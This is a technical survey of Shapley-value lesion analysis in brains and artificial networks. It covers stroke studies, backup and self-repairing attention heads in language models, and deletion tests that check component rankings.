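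*Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (Keinan, Kaufman, Sachs and colleagues, 2004) uses data from lesion and cooling experiments on spatial attention in cats. Experiments on the reversal of neglect suit the method because an experimenter can cool neither, either or both of two regions, one in each hemisphere, which covers all four coalitions. In an idealized version, the payoff is 1 if the cat notices things on its left and 0 if it doesn't.

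| Regions working | Notices things on its left |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| right only | 1 |
| left only | 0 |
| neither | 1 |

Single lesions give the right region a score of 1 and the left region a score of 0. When both regions start out lesioned, restoring the left one first lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, and restoring the right one then raises it back to 1. In the opposite order, the payoff stays at 1. The Shapley values are therefore +1/2 for the right region, whose value comes entirely from counteracting the left one, and −1/2 for the left. The negative value fits the usual explanation of this kind of neglect as an imbalance between the hemispheres, not blindness.

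The result depends on the payoff, as it does in artificial networks. If the payoff counts attention to both sides, each region helps one side and harms the other, and both get a Shapley value of zero. Functional contribution analysis can't represent this game, because no increasing function can give a high score when both regions are intact or both are lesioned, but a low score when only one is intact.

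### When the experimenter cannot choose the lesions

Researchers can't choose where a stroke damages a patient's brain, so most of the coalitions (sets of intact regions) that the Shapley formula needs never occur in a clinic. Dividing a hemisphere into only 13 regions already gives 8,192 coalitions. Studies usually train a predictor on the available patients, use it to estimate the score for every missing coalition, and compute Shapley values from the estimates.

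In an early study, *Multiperturbation analysis of distributed neural networks* (2009), Kaufman, Serfaty and colleagues analyzed scores from only 23 people with right-hemisphere strokes on a standard test for neglect, which requires marking the middle of a line. The regions with the largest contributions included several in the parietal lobe, and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. They used a threshold to classify each region as damaged or intact, which discards information because a stroke often destroys only part of a region.

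Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, keep the information about partial damage by describing each patient with a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that record how much of each region still works. In a coalition, each region is either intact (1) or gone (0). To estimate a coalition's score, their predictor gives each patient the weight exp(−b × d), where d is the sum of the squared differences between the patient's list and the coalition's, and b controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. Patients whose damage is closest to the coalition's therefore get the most weight. To anchor the estimates, they add two invented patients, one with no damage and a perfect score and one with total damage and a score of zero. Ofir-Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor must extrapolate, because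 it is fitted to patients with partial damage but estimates scores for brains in which every region is either intact or gone.

They also use a formula that works with average payoffs instead of marginal contributions. Let K be the number of regions, M the score of an undamaged brain, and v<sub>j</sub>(i) the average payoff of all coalitions of size j that include region i. Then

φ<sub>i</sub> = M/K + R(i) − (the average of R over all regions)

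R(i) = v<sub>K−1</sub>(i)/1 + v<sub>K−2</sub>(i)/2 + … + v<sub>1</sub>(i)/(K − 1)

In the three-component game, A is in two coalitions of size two, with payoffs of 0 and 1, so R(A) is 1/2. R(B) is also 1/2, and R(C) is 1. The average of the three is 2/3, so A's share is 1/3 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/6 and C's is 1/3 + 1 − 2/3 = 2/3, as before.

The later terms of R describe brains with most regions missing. These terms tend towards zero, but the errors in the predicted scores don't shrink, so Ofir-Geva and colleagues drop the terms beyond a certain depth. Held and Yang similarly stop ablating attention heads halfway. If only the first term is kept, the regions rank in the same order as under single lesions.

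Prediction errors also pull the shares towards the average. If a predictor returned the same score for every incomplete coalition, all the regions would be interchangeable and each would get M/K. On a 60-point scale with ten regions, a region that does nothing would then get 6 points. Real predictors are better, but their errors still have this effect, so Ofir-Geva and colleagues compare each region with the average share instead of with zero. The null-player axiom therefore doesn't help to find the useless regions.

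The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which they had chosen the regions that mattered. It found 75 per cent of those regions and correctly ruled out about 90 per cent of the others. They then applied it to 107 patients who had recently had a first stroke and whose arm movement clinicians had scored on the Fugl-Meyer scale. After damage to the left hemisphere, the largest contributions came from areas that plan movement, such as the supplementary motor cortex. After damage to the right hemisphere, they came from areas that carry out movement, including the primary motor cortex and the brainstem. The patients' remaining arm movement also depended on a wider set of regions after left-hemisphere damage. These findings are less secure than the simulation might suggest, because the method missed a quarter of the important regions even in the simulation, and the comparison splits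 107 patients into two groups.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to analyse several brain regions together. *Ground truth validation of uni and multivariate lesion inference* reports simulations in which MSA and another multi-region method did considerably better than region-by-region tests, but Ofir-Geva and colleagues cite other simulations in which multi-region methods did no better at finding the important regions. The choice of predictor may matter less than expected. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, got almost identical results from several variants of MSA on 148 stroke patients, although they did recommend one predictor over the others. This agreement doesn't show that the results are right, since all the variants are fitted to data from the same patients. Toba, Malherbe and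 colleagues (2025) applied MSA to movement problems again in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*.

### Nineteen neurons that play Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag avoided the shortage of lesions by analysing an artificial network. They wanted one small enough to examine completely, so they used an evolutionary algorithm to design a network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve input neurons received a compressed description of two successive frames of the game, six output neurons each represented a possible action, and there was one other neuron. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

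They silenced each neuron and cut each connection one at a time, and scored each lesion in 512 trials of 16 games. Then they sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, and estimated Shapley values from about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. They could only sample the combinations because the 51 connections alone have about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> possible combinations.

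The single-lesion results were puzzling because silencing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and its self-connection first among the connections. It also gave a large negative value to the connection from input neuron −4 (inputs have negative numbers) to neuron 0, although that connection had seemed unimportant in the single lesions.

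The wiring explains the results for the two connections. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. If only the loop is cut, the excitation takes over and the player freezes. Without the input, there is no excitation to inhibit, so cutting both connections restores the score. If we call normal play 1 and freezing 0, the payoffs are the same as the idealized cat's, with the loop as the right region and the input as the left one.

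Neuron 0's high rank is harder to explain. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace it to the loop, but silencing neuron 0 removes the loop, the excitation and the "no action" output, and the network then plays normally. The neuron's large share must come from coalitions in which other neurons are also silent, and the mechanism Fakhar and Hilgetag describe doesn't show what it contributes there. The Shapley ranking is informative about these connections, but it may not describe neuron 0's role in the intact network better than the single lesion does.

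Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured interactions. For a pair of elements, they compute the Shapley value of the two as a single player, then subtract the Shapley value of each with the other lesioned. In the idealized game, the pair has value 0, the input alone −1 and the loop alone 0, so the interaction is +1. With two players, this is the pair's Harsanyi dividend. The loop and the input also had by far the strongest positive interaction in the real network, although the estimates for all pairs used only 100 orderings.

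Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to reduce the score more. This agreement between the two single-lesion measures was misleading, because the size of the change in correlations was not related to the Shapley values. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024), Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues further studied the difference between a unit's activity and its contribution, using a version of the method that follows the contribution over time.

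### Digits, experts and faces

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues (2025) applied the neuroscientists' method to larger networks and released software for it. They began with small networks that had one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons and recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained some with regularization, which penalises large weights, and others without it. To ablate a neuron, they set its activation to zero.

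Regularization made the networks depend on fewer neurons. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 with the highest Shapley values reduced the regularized networks to chance accuracy, but left the unregularized ones at 50 per cent. Removing the other 160 did not harm the regularized networks and slightly harmed the unregularized ones.

Dixit and colleagues summarise this spread with an index. They square each neuron's value, divide it by the sum of the squares to get p<sub>i</sub>, and compute

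D = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> / log N

where N is the number of neurons. D is 1 if all the neurons have values of equal size and 0 if one neuron does everything. If 40 of 200 neurons shared the work equally and the rest did nothing, D would be about 0.70. Squaring keeps harmful neurons from cancelling useful ones, but it also means that D can't tell them apart. The index was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for 1, which is little more than a straight line. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, relied on similar neurons.

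Shapley values can also be used to test the common assumption that neurons with large weights are important. Without regularization, a neuron's average weight was almost unrelated to its Shapley value in networks with about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the number the task needed. The relation was stronger in larger networks, and it was strong under L1 regularization, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

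The largest network in the study was Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. For every token, a router picks two of the eight experts in each layer. Dixit and colleagues treated the 256 experts as players and used nine small tasks: three kinds of arithmetic, identifying five languages, and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orderings of the experts, which took just under nine days on one graphics card, or about three seconds per coalition.

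Experts in the first six layers tended to matter for all the tasks. In later layers, the experts that mattered for arithmetic were mostly different from those that mattered for languages or capitals. Removing expert 3 in layer 1 (counting from zero) cut average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made no significant difference. Because removing this expert alone does so much damage, testing each expert singly would have found it with about a thousandth of the computation needed for Shapley values.

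Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic ranking on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, on which the model scored about 65 per cent. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly, perhaps because the router sometimes sends it tokens that another expert would handle better. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, 27 per cent of the total, reduced accuracy by 14 per cent. Removing a single top expert reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking clearly separates important experts from unimportant ones, even on problems it wasn't based on. But the test didn't include removing experts at random or in order of their single-removal effects, so it doesn't show what measuring combinations of experts added. A low rank may also just mean that the router rarely chose an expert for the prompts used in the ranking.

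For networks that output an image, Dixit and colleagues use the whole image as the payoff. A component's marginal contribution is then also an image, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the outputs with and without that component in a coalition. They call the average of these differences over orderings the component's Shapley mode. Each pixel is in effect a separate game, but all the games use the same coalitions, so the network needs no extra runs. The results do take far more memory.

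They tried this on a face generator with 1,987 filters, using 32 generated faces. Filters in the first layer affected large facial features, and those in later layers affected edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer supplied the red, green and blue of the picture. Image classifiers usually have the reverse order, with edges first.

Dixit and colleagues grouped filters with similar modes and removed whole groups. Without the group for brown hair, the generator drew blond people. Without the group for teeth, it drew smiles with closed lips. Removing the groups for teeth and eyes together left a dark patch around the eyes. These are a few chosen examples, but unlike a score, they test whether removing the filters changes the part of the picture that their modes point to. The hair result also shows a limit of pixel values. Other filters determine what appears when the brown-hair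 group is removed, so the group does more than add brown pixels to a blank image.

### What carries over from brains to networks

Neuroscientists also worry that lesions produce states that never occur naturally. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* raises this concern and advises caution about conclusions from disturbing a single point in a complex network. Lesions at several points would help, but they are not an option in human subjects. In an artificial network, researchers can ablate any combination of components, so they don't need to predict the results for missing coalitions from whatever injuries are available. If they do use a predictor to save computation, they can check it by running some of the predicted coalitions, which stroke researchers can't do.

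In an artificial network, a researcher can also undo an ablation completely and test the next coalition on the same inputs with the same weights. Cooling brain regions in cats comes close to this. Stroke patients, however, have different brains and different histories, and MSA has to treat them all as one network with different parts missing. Some noise can remain even in an artificial network, which is why Fakhar and Hilgetag needed so many games per lesion.

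A larger difference is that brains can recover from damage. In *Association between superior longitudinal fasciculus, motor recovery, and motor outcome after stroke*, the median arm score of 16 patients rose from 33.5 about three weeks after the stroke to 49 about two months after it. A patient's score therefore depends on when the clinician measures it, and a region may look unimportant because other regions have taken over its function. The weights of an ablated network stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Backup heads in a language model do compensate, but they do so immediately, using functions already present in the trained network, so the Shapley values describe that network and not its capacity to relearn.

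Fakhar and Hilgetag propose building simulated networks from maps of human brain connections, using MSA to predict which regions matter, and then testing the predictions with brain stimulation. A similar approach already works for flies. *Connectomes* (2026) describes how researchers silence neurons in a simulation of the whole fly brain and check the predictions by silencing the same neurons in living flies. Researchers can still change individual synapses on that scale only in the simulation.

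## How credit is split among redundant and backup components

When a researcher ablates one head in a language model, other heads may compensate for part of its effect in the same run. One-at-a-time patching and the Shapley value assign credit differently in this case, so the same head can look minor under one method and important under the other.

### A partial backup

Suppose component A does a job worth 1 to the network, and component B can do a fraction r of that job when A is ablated. The payoff is 0 with both ablated, r with only B intact, and 1 whenever A is intact, so B adds nothing in that case.

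Suppose component A does a job in full, and backup component B can do a fraction r of it when A is missing. One-at-a-time patching gives A a score of 1 − r, because B covers the rest, and gives B a score of 0. The Shapley value averages what each component adds over the two orders in which they can be restored. A adds 1 if it comes first and 1 − r if it comes second, for an average of 1 − r/2. B adds r if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of r/2. If r is 0.7, the Shapley values are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, while the one-at-a-time scores are 0.3 and 0.

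The gap comes from the pair's Harsanyi dividend, 1 − 1 − r = −r, which corrects for counting the shared part of the job twice. The Shapley value subtracts r/2 from each component's individual value. One-at-a-time patching subtracts the full r from both, so the patching scores add up to 1 − r instead of 1.

The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Suppose a third component, D, has no backup and always adds 0.5 to the payoff. Both methods give D a score of 0.5, so D ranks above A under one-at-a-time patching and below it under the Shapley value. The patching ranking correctly shows that ablating D alone does more damage than ablating A alone. The Shapley ranking credits A for what it contributes in every ordinary run, even though B could replace most of that contribution.

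The formulas also hold when the backup does the job better than the original. If r is 1.2, ablating A improves the result, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

All of this requires B to be one of the players. If the researcher computes Shapley values only for a shortlist of heads that excludes B, B stays intact in every coalition. Restoring A then always adds 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.3. A shortlist can therefore hide a component's contribution, just as one-at-a-time patching does.

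### Several copies beside an indispensable component

Now suppose that any one of k identical copies can do a job, and that the network also needs another component, C. The payoff is 1 if C and at least one copy are intact, and 0 otherwise. With two copies, this is the three-component game used above to introduce the formula.

A copy raises the payoff only if C is already there and no other copy is. In a random order of all k + 1 components, this happens when C comes first and that copy comes second, which has probability 1/(k + 1) × 1/k = 1/(k(k + 1)). This is each copy's Shapley value, so the copies together get 1/(k + 1) and C gets the remaining k/(k + 1).

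| Number of copies | Each copy | All copies together | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 9 | 1/90 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

Each copy's share falls as the number of copies rises, since they do one job between them. Their joint share falls too, although the network needs the job just as much with nine copies as with one. The lost credit goes to C, because with more copies, C is more often the last component needed to complete a working set. If the network didn't need C, each of the k copies would get 1/k and their joint share would stay at 1.

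Splitting a job among parts that are all necessary has the opposite effect and raises their joint share of the credit. If the network needs C and all k parts, the k + 1 components are interchangeable and get 1/(k + 1) each. Four necessary parts therefore get 4/5 of the credit between them, while four copies get 1/5. The joint share depends on how the network distributes the job over its components.

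Whether this is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know. The Shapley value is the average effect of losing a component when a random set of others is already gone. A job with nine copies is seldom the reason the network fails under random damage, so someone looking for its weak points is right to worry about C. But a researcher who reads the ranking as a list of what the network does will put a vital function near the bottom because it is well backed up. She may also underestimate the effect of deletion, because the four copies have a joint share of 0.2, but deleting all of them reduces the payoff from 1 to 0.

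An analyst can keep the number of copies from affecting their total credit by treating them as one player. The game then has two players, the group of copies and component C. Both are necessary, so the group gets 1/2 for any number of copies, and the analyst can divide that equally among its members. But she has to know which components are copies, and finding that out may have been the purpose of the calculation. A bad grouping can also make the split worse. If there are two copies and she groups one of them with C, that group can do the task alone, so it gets 1 and the other copy gets 0. In the original game, their shares were 5/6 and 1/6.

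Grouping heads by layer, the easiest choice, would often separate a head from its backups, because backups tend to sit in later layers. Grouping also hides the difference between components that usually do a job and those that could do it but usually don't. In the partial-backup game, for example, A and B grouped as one player get a single value of 1.

### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions of activation patching noising and denoising. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run.

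In a two-player game, a component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the other component is present, which noising measures, and what it adds when the other is absent, which denoising measures.

| Relation between A and B | Noising scores | Denoising scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
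| B can do 70 per cent of A's job | 0.3 and 0 | 1 and 0.7 | 0.65 and 0.35 |

The Shapley value identifies both components in every case, but it doesn't show whether they form an OR or an AND. The two patching scores together do show this, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes building circuits by patching in both directions. It adds that noising also finds components whose effects add up. Testing 144 heads in both directions takes fewer than 300 runs, far fewer than a Shapley estimate needs.

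The average of a component's noising and denoising scores equals its Shapley value as long as components interact only in pairs. When three or more components interact jointly, the Shapley value doesn't have to lie between the two scores. In the game with C and two copies, a copy adds nothing when everything else is present, because the other copy already does the same job. It also adds nothing when everything else is absent, because C is missing. Both scores are 0, so a researcher who combined noising and denoising would miss both copies, even though each has a Shapley value of 1/6.

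Denoising may also differ from the Shapley calculation because it usually inserts the output that a component produced in the clean run, whereas an intact component in a coalition works with whatever inputs the ablated network gives it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its saved output already includes the head's contribution. Denoising the head alone has no effect on the answer.

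In a coalition game on the clean prompt, the head and the neuron are both necessary, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Averaging the noising and denoising scores instead gives 1/2 to the head and 1 to the neuron, for a total of 1.5, because the neuron comes later and is credited again for the head's work. To avoid this double counting, the researcher has to let the restored component recompute its output.

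### The name movers and their backups

The best-known backup components in a real model are the backup name movers of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating the three name mover heads, searching again for heads that directly affected the output, and keeping the eight with the largest effects.

The eight backup heads are not identical copies like those in the game above. Before the ablation, four of them closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names in the sentence and copied both, one mostly copied the first mention of the giver, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts may become redundant on a narrow task. That makes partial backup a more realistic model than identical copies.

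Because of the backup heads, "Interpretability in the Wild" also applies a stricter test than faithfulness to its 26-head circuit. The test removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two logit differences should stay close. The circuit passed when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, such as all the name movers. But a search that picked heads one by one to maximize the gap found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the intact model's logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves some of the dependence among heads unexplained, even though it includes the backups.

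The label "backup" fits these heads only on this task. Rushing and Nanda (discussed below) observed the same heads moving names in ordinary runs on more general text. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names. A Shapley calculation on general text could therefore credit these heads for moving names in ordinary runs as well as for replacing the name movers.

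### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, because it rewards robustness. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

The experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. It measured a direct and a total effect for each attention layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer through the residual stream, ignoring any use that later layers make of it. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a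 layer's output should also disrupt the later layers.

When an attention layer was ablated, later layers changed their own contributions and partly made up for the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. Feed-forward blocks near the end of the network normally push the score of the top answer down, and they pushed less when an attention layer that raised it was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and feed-forward responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The feed-forward blocks accounted for more of the response the deeper the ablated layer was, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

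The feed-forward response comes from what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's contribution. This is not a backup and should be credited differently. Suppose A adds 1 to the score and a later component E removes 0.7 of it. The payoff is 1 with A alone, 0 with E alone and 0.3 with both.

| Second component | One-at-a-time scores | Shapley values | Total |
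|---|---|---|---|
| B, a backup that can do 70 per cent of the job | A 0.3, B 0 | A 0.65, B 0.35 | 1 |
| E, an eraser that cancels 70 per cent of the job | A 0.3, E −0.7 | A 0.65, E −0.35 | 0.3 |

A's scores are the same in both games, so they can't distinguish a backup from an eraser. The second component's Shapley value can, because it is positive for a backup and negative for an eraser. The 70 per cent that McGrath and colleagues measured combines both kinds of response, so it isn't an estimate of r in the backup formula. Separating the two in a coalition game requires ablating the later components as well.

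McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produces an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the parts that would compensate if that layer were removed. The Shapley value splits the credit, so it gives the backup, B, credit for something B does only in damaged networks. Someone explaining a single ordinary run might reasonably prefer to give B none. McGrath and colleagues point instead to a formal theory of "actual causality", which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked on, as a possible way to settle the question. They also warn that "more important network components are more likely to be robust to ablation". If so, the functions that receive low joint credit because they are well duplicated will tend to be important ones.

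### Self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair happens outside narrow tasks and when only one head is ablated. They ablated heads in several model families on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3.

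Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. The Shapley value can handle this variation in principle, because additivity makes a head's share the average of its shares on the individual tokens. The split therefore depends on the average of the repaired fraction r, and a researcher needs many tokens to estimate it.

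LayerNorm can cause self-repair even when no other component compensates for the one removed. This normalization step, applied before the model computes its scores, divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the scores. Suppose two heads each add 3 units in the direction of the right answer, and the stream also contains 4 units in an unrelated direction. The answer's score is 3/5 = 0.6 with one head and 6/√52, or about 0.83, with both. Ablating either head lowers the score by 0.23, compared with 0.42 if the divisor stayed fixed, so the heads look partly redundant although neither responds to the other. The Shapley value of each head is 0.42.

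Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of 30 per cent for LayerNorm's contribution, which they describe once as a share of the self-repair and once as a share of the head's direct effect. The replacement value also matters. When they resampled the output of one head in a small model, LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they set the output to zero, it shrank on all of them. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed, but fixing it changes the game because the payoff no longer describes the network as it would really run.

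A second source of compensation is erasure by a few neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, whose feed-forward blocks have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's contribution on more than 40 per cent of the tokens tested. But the neurons that compensate differ from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested. Each neuron's average Shapley value over many prompts would then be small, even if a handful of neurons mattered a lot on each prompt.

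Rushing and Nanda's conclusion is fairly reassuring for circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so a head usually still stands out even when self-repair removes most of its measured effect. Researchers are most likely to miss heads near the cut-off and heads in tasks where the repair is complete. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation only, that some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

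Rushing and Nanda suggest that models often solve a task step by step, with each layer reducing the remaining error. If an early head removes the error, later heads have nothing left to correct. If that head is missing, the error remains in the residual stream and a later head reduces it. This would explain why a model trained without dropout has backup heads. Rushing and Nanda call the idea speculative and list evidence against it, including circuits whose heads have to act in a fixed sequence.

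### Corrections between neighbouring layers

More recent work suggests that later layers counteract earlier ones in ordinary runs too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite). Layers further apart showed no such opposition. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

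In these models, ablating a layer thus tends to also remove part of the next layer's output, as in the game with E. This fits Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu's argument that ablation only releases a push that already exists. However, the similarity compares directions in the stream, and a layer can reverse part of another's output without changing the model's answer. The similarity therefore doesn't measure how much credit the two layers would share on a given task.

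The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups of the name movers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain its absence, since GPT-2 and Phi-3, which also lacks the pattern, both include dropout in their designs. The corrections also take time to develop. OLMo 7B had none after 5 per cent of its training, but they appeared at about 21 per cent and then grew stronger.

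### Shapley values for known backups

A limited literature search found no study that reports Shapley values for heads already known to be backups. Aghilar and colleagues come closest. Besides the ten-head game, they analysed 26 heads in GPT-2 small, six of which they label as backup name movers. For each head, they report the smallest and largest marginal contribution to the logit difference, and the contribution when they restore that head while the other 25 are ablated, but not the Shapley value.

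| Head | Their label | Smallest | Restored first | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.573 | −0.525 | 2.035 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.721 | −0.616 | 0.977 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.172 | −0.141 | 0.513 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.538 | −0.350 | 0.409 |
| 11.3 | Backup | −0.104 | −0.036 | 0.016 |

A head's Shapley value is an average of its marginal contributions, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. These bounds put head 11.3's value close to zero but barely constrain head 9.9's. They are also only approximate, because 26 heads form 67 million coalitions and Aghilar and colleagues presumably measured only a sample.

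Head 9.9 shows why neither direction of patching is enough for these heads. Restoring it first does harm, probably because the heads that steer its attention away from the wrong name are still missing. When it is ablated first, with all the other heads intact, its backups compensate. Its largest contribution in the 26-head game, 2.035, probably comes from a coalition in between. In the ten-head game, where the six labelled backups were not players and stayed intact throughout, its largest contribution was only 0.534. The partial-backup game predicts a lower value when the backup is left off the shortlist, although the 26-head game also added ten heads besides the backups.

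Aghilar and colleagues describe head 9.6 as a known backup, but Wang and colleagues classify it as one of the three main name movers. Aghilar and colleagues also state that heads with the same role mostly duplicate one another, but in their ten-head game, the three name movers tended on average to help one another (0.272) more than to replace one another (0.165).

An approximate Shapley value can also undervalue duplicate components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* approximates the value using only the dividends of single heads and pairs, then prunes the heads with the lowest values. Its payoff is the entropy of the heads' attention choices, which is higher when the choices vary more. Suppose three heads always make the same choice, with entropy H. Any group of them also has entropy H, so each head has a dividend of H and each pair a dividend of −H. The approximation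 gives each head H − ½(H + H) = 0, although the exact Shapley value is H/3. With four identical heads, it gives −H/2 each. It would therefore rank all the copies last, and pruning them together would remove their function entirely.

The missing calculation for GPT-2 small would take little compute. The three name movers and their eight backups form 2,048 coalitions, twice as many as Aghilar and colleagues ran for their ten heads in about 21 minutes on one processor.

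## Testing the rankings by removing the top components

Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a network with thousands of filters, so researchers have no exact ranking to check an estimate against. Instead, they use the deletion test. They ablate components cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and measure the network's performance after each step. They repeat this with other rankings and a random order, and prefer the ranking whose removals lower performance fastest.

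### Inception-v3 without its top filters

Ghorbani and Zou ran the test in 2020 on the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. They computed the Shapley values for accuracy on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, then removed the top filters and measured accuracy on 25,000 other photographs. In both steps, they removed a filter by replacing its output with its mean output.

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
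| none | 74% |
| top 10 | 38% |
| top 20 | 8% |
| top 30 | chance |
| 20 at random | no change |

Twenty filters are about 0.1 per cent of the network, so the network depends heavily on very few of its filters. The comparison with random filters is less fair than it looks, though, because the 100 filters with the highest values tend to lie in the early layers. These have fewer filters than the later layers, so 20 random filters come mostly from later layers. A fairer random set would have the same number of filters from each layer as the top 20. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) applies the test to attention heads and also draws its random orders from all heads regardless of layer.

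A small experiment suggests that the layer can matter a great deal. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated three randomly chosen early-layer heads, one at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Removing two of them barely changed its accuracy on school maths problems, but removing the third lowered it by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from three heads, but a test that compares top-ranked early components with random ones from any layer needs a better baseline.

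### Single classes and rival scores

Ghorbani and Zou then changed the payoff to the share of one class's images that the network recognises. They excluded the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and ranked the rest. For each of four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. Overall accuracy held up partly because they had already excluded the filters that contributed most to it. The class-specific filters were more common in the deeper layers.

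On these four classes, the Shapley ranking beat rankings by a filter's weight size, output size and one-at-a-time score. Ghorbani and Zou show this only as curves. They do not compare the overall ranking with one based on one-at-a-time scores.

"Neuron Shapley: Discovering the Responsible Neurons" gives more results for conductance, a gradient-based score that was then the best-performing method of its kind. Reducing Inception-v3 to chance accuracy required removing about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance as when they were ranked by Shapley value. The paper also compares the two rankings on the carousel class.

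| Top filters removed | Carousels recognised, Shapley ranking | Carousels recognised, conductance ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 64% |
| 20 | 8% | 40% |

Each percentage comes from 25 test images, so 8 per cent is two carousel images and 40 per cent is ten. A gap of eight images is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result covers one class out of a thousand.

The comparison for overall accuracy has a different weakness. Ghorbani and Zou followed the usual procedure for conductance and averaged it over 100 images, while the Shapley run drew its batches from 25,000. Some of the Shapley values' advantage could therefore come from the extra data, but that can't explain the carousel result, where both methods used 25 images. On the same cluster, conductance took 19 hours and the Shapley values took 21.

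### Dropout

Ghorbani and Zou suspected that dropout would change the values, because it encourages filters to work independently. They trained a second SqueezeNet on the same faces, this time dropping each filter with probability one half. It reached 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent for the original.

The new network's Shapley values were more concentrated around zero. It withstood the removal of high-value filters better than the original, and it kept working after losing almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked. But removing the top 30 of its 2,976 filters still ruined it.

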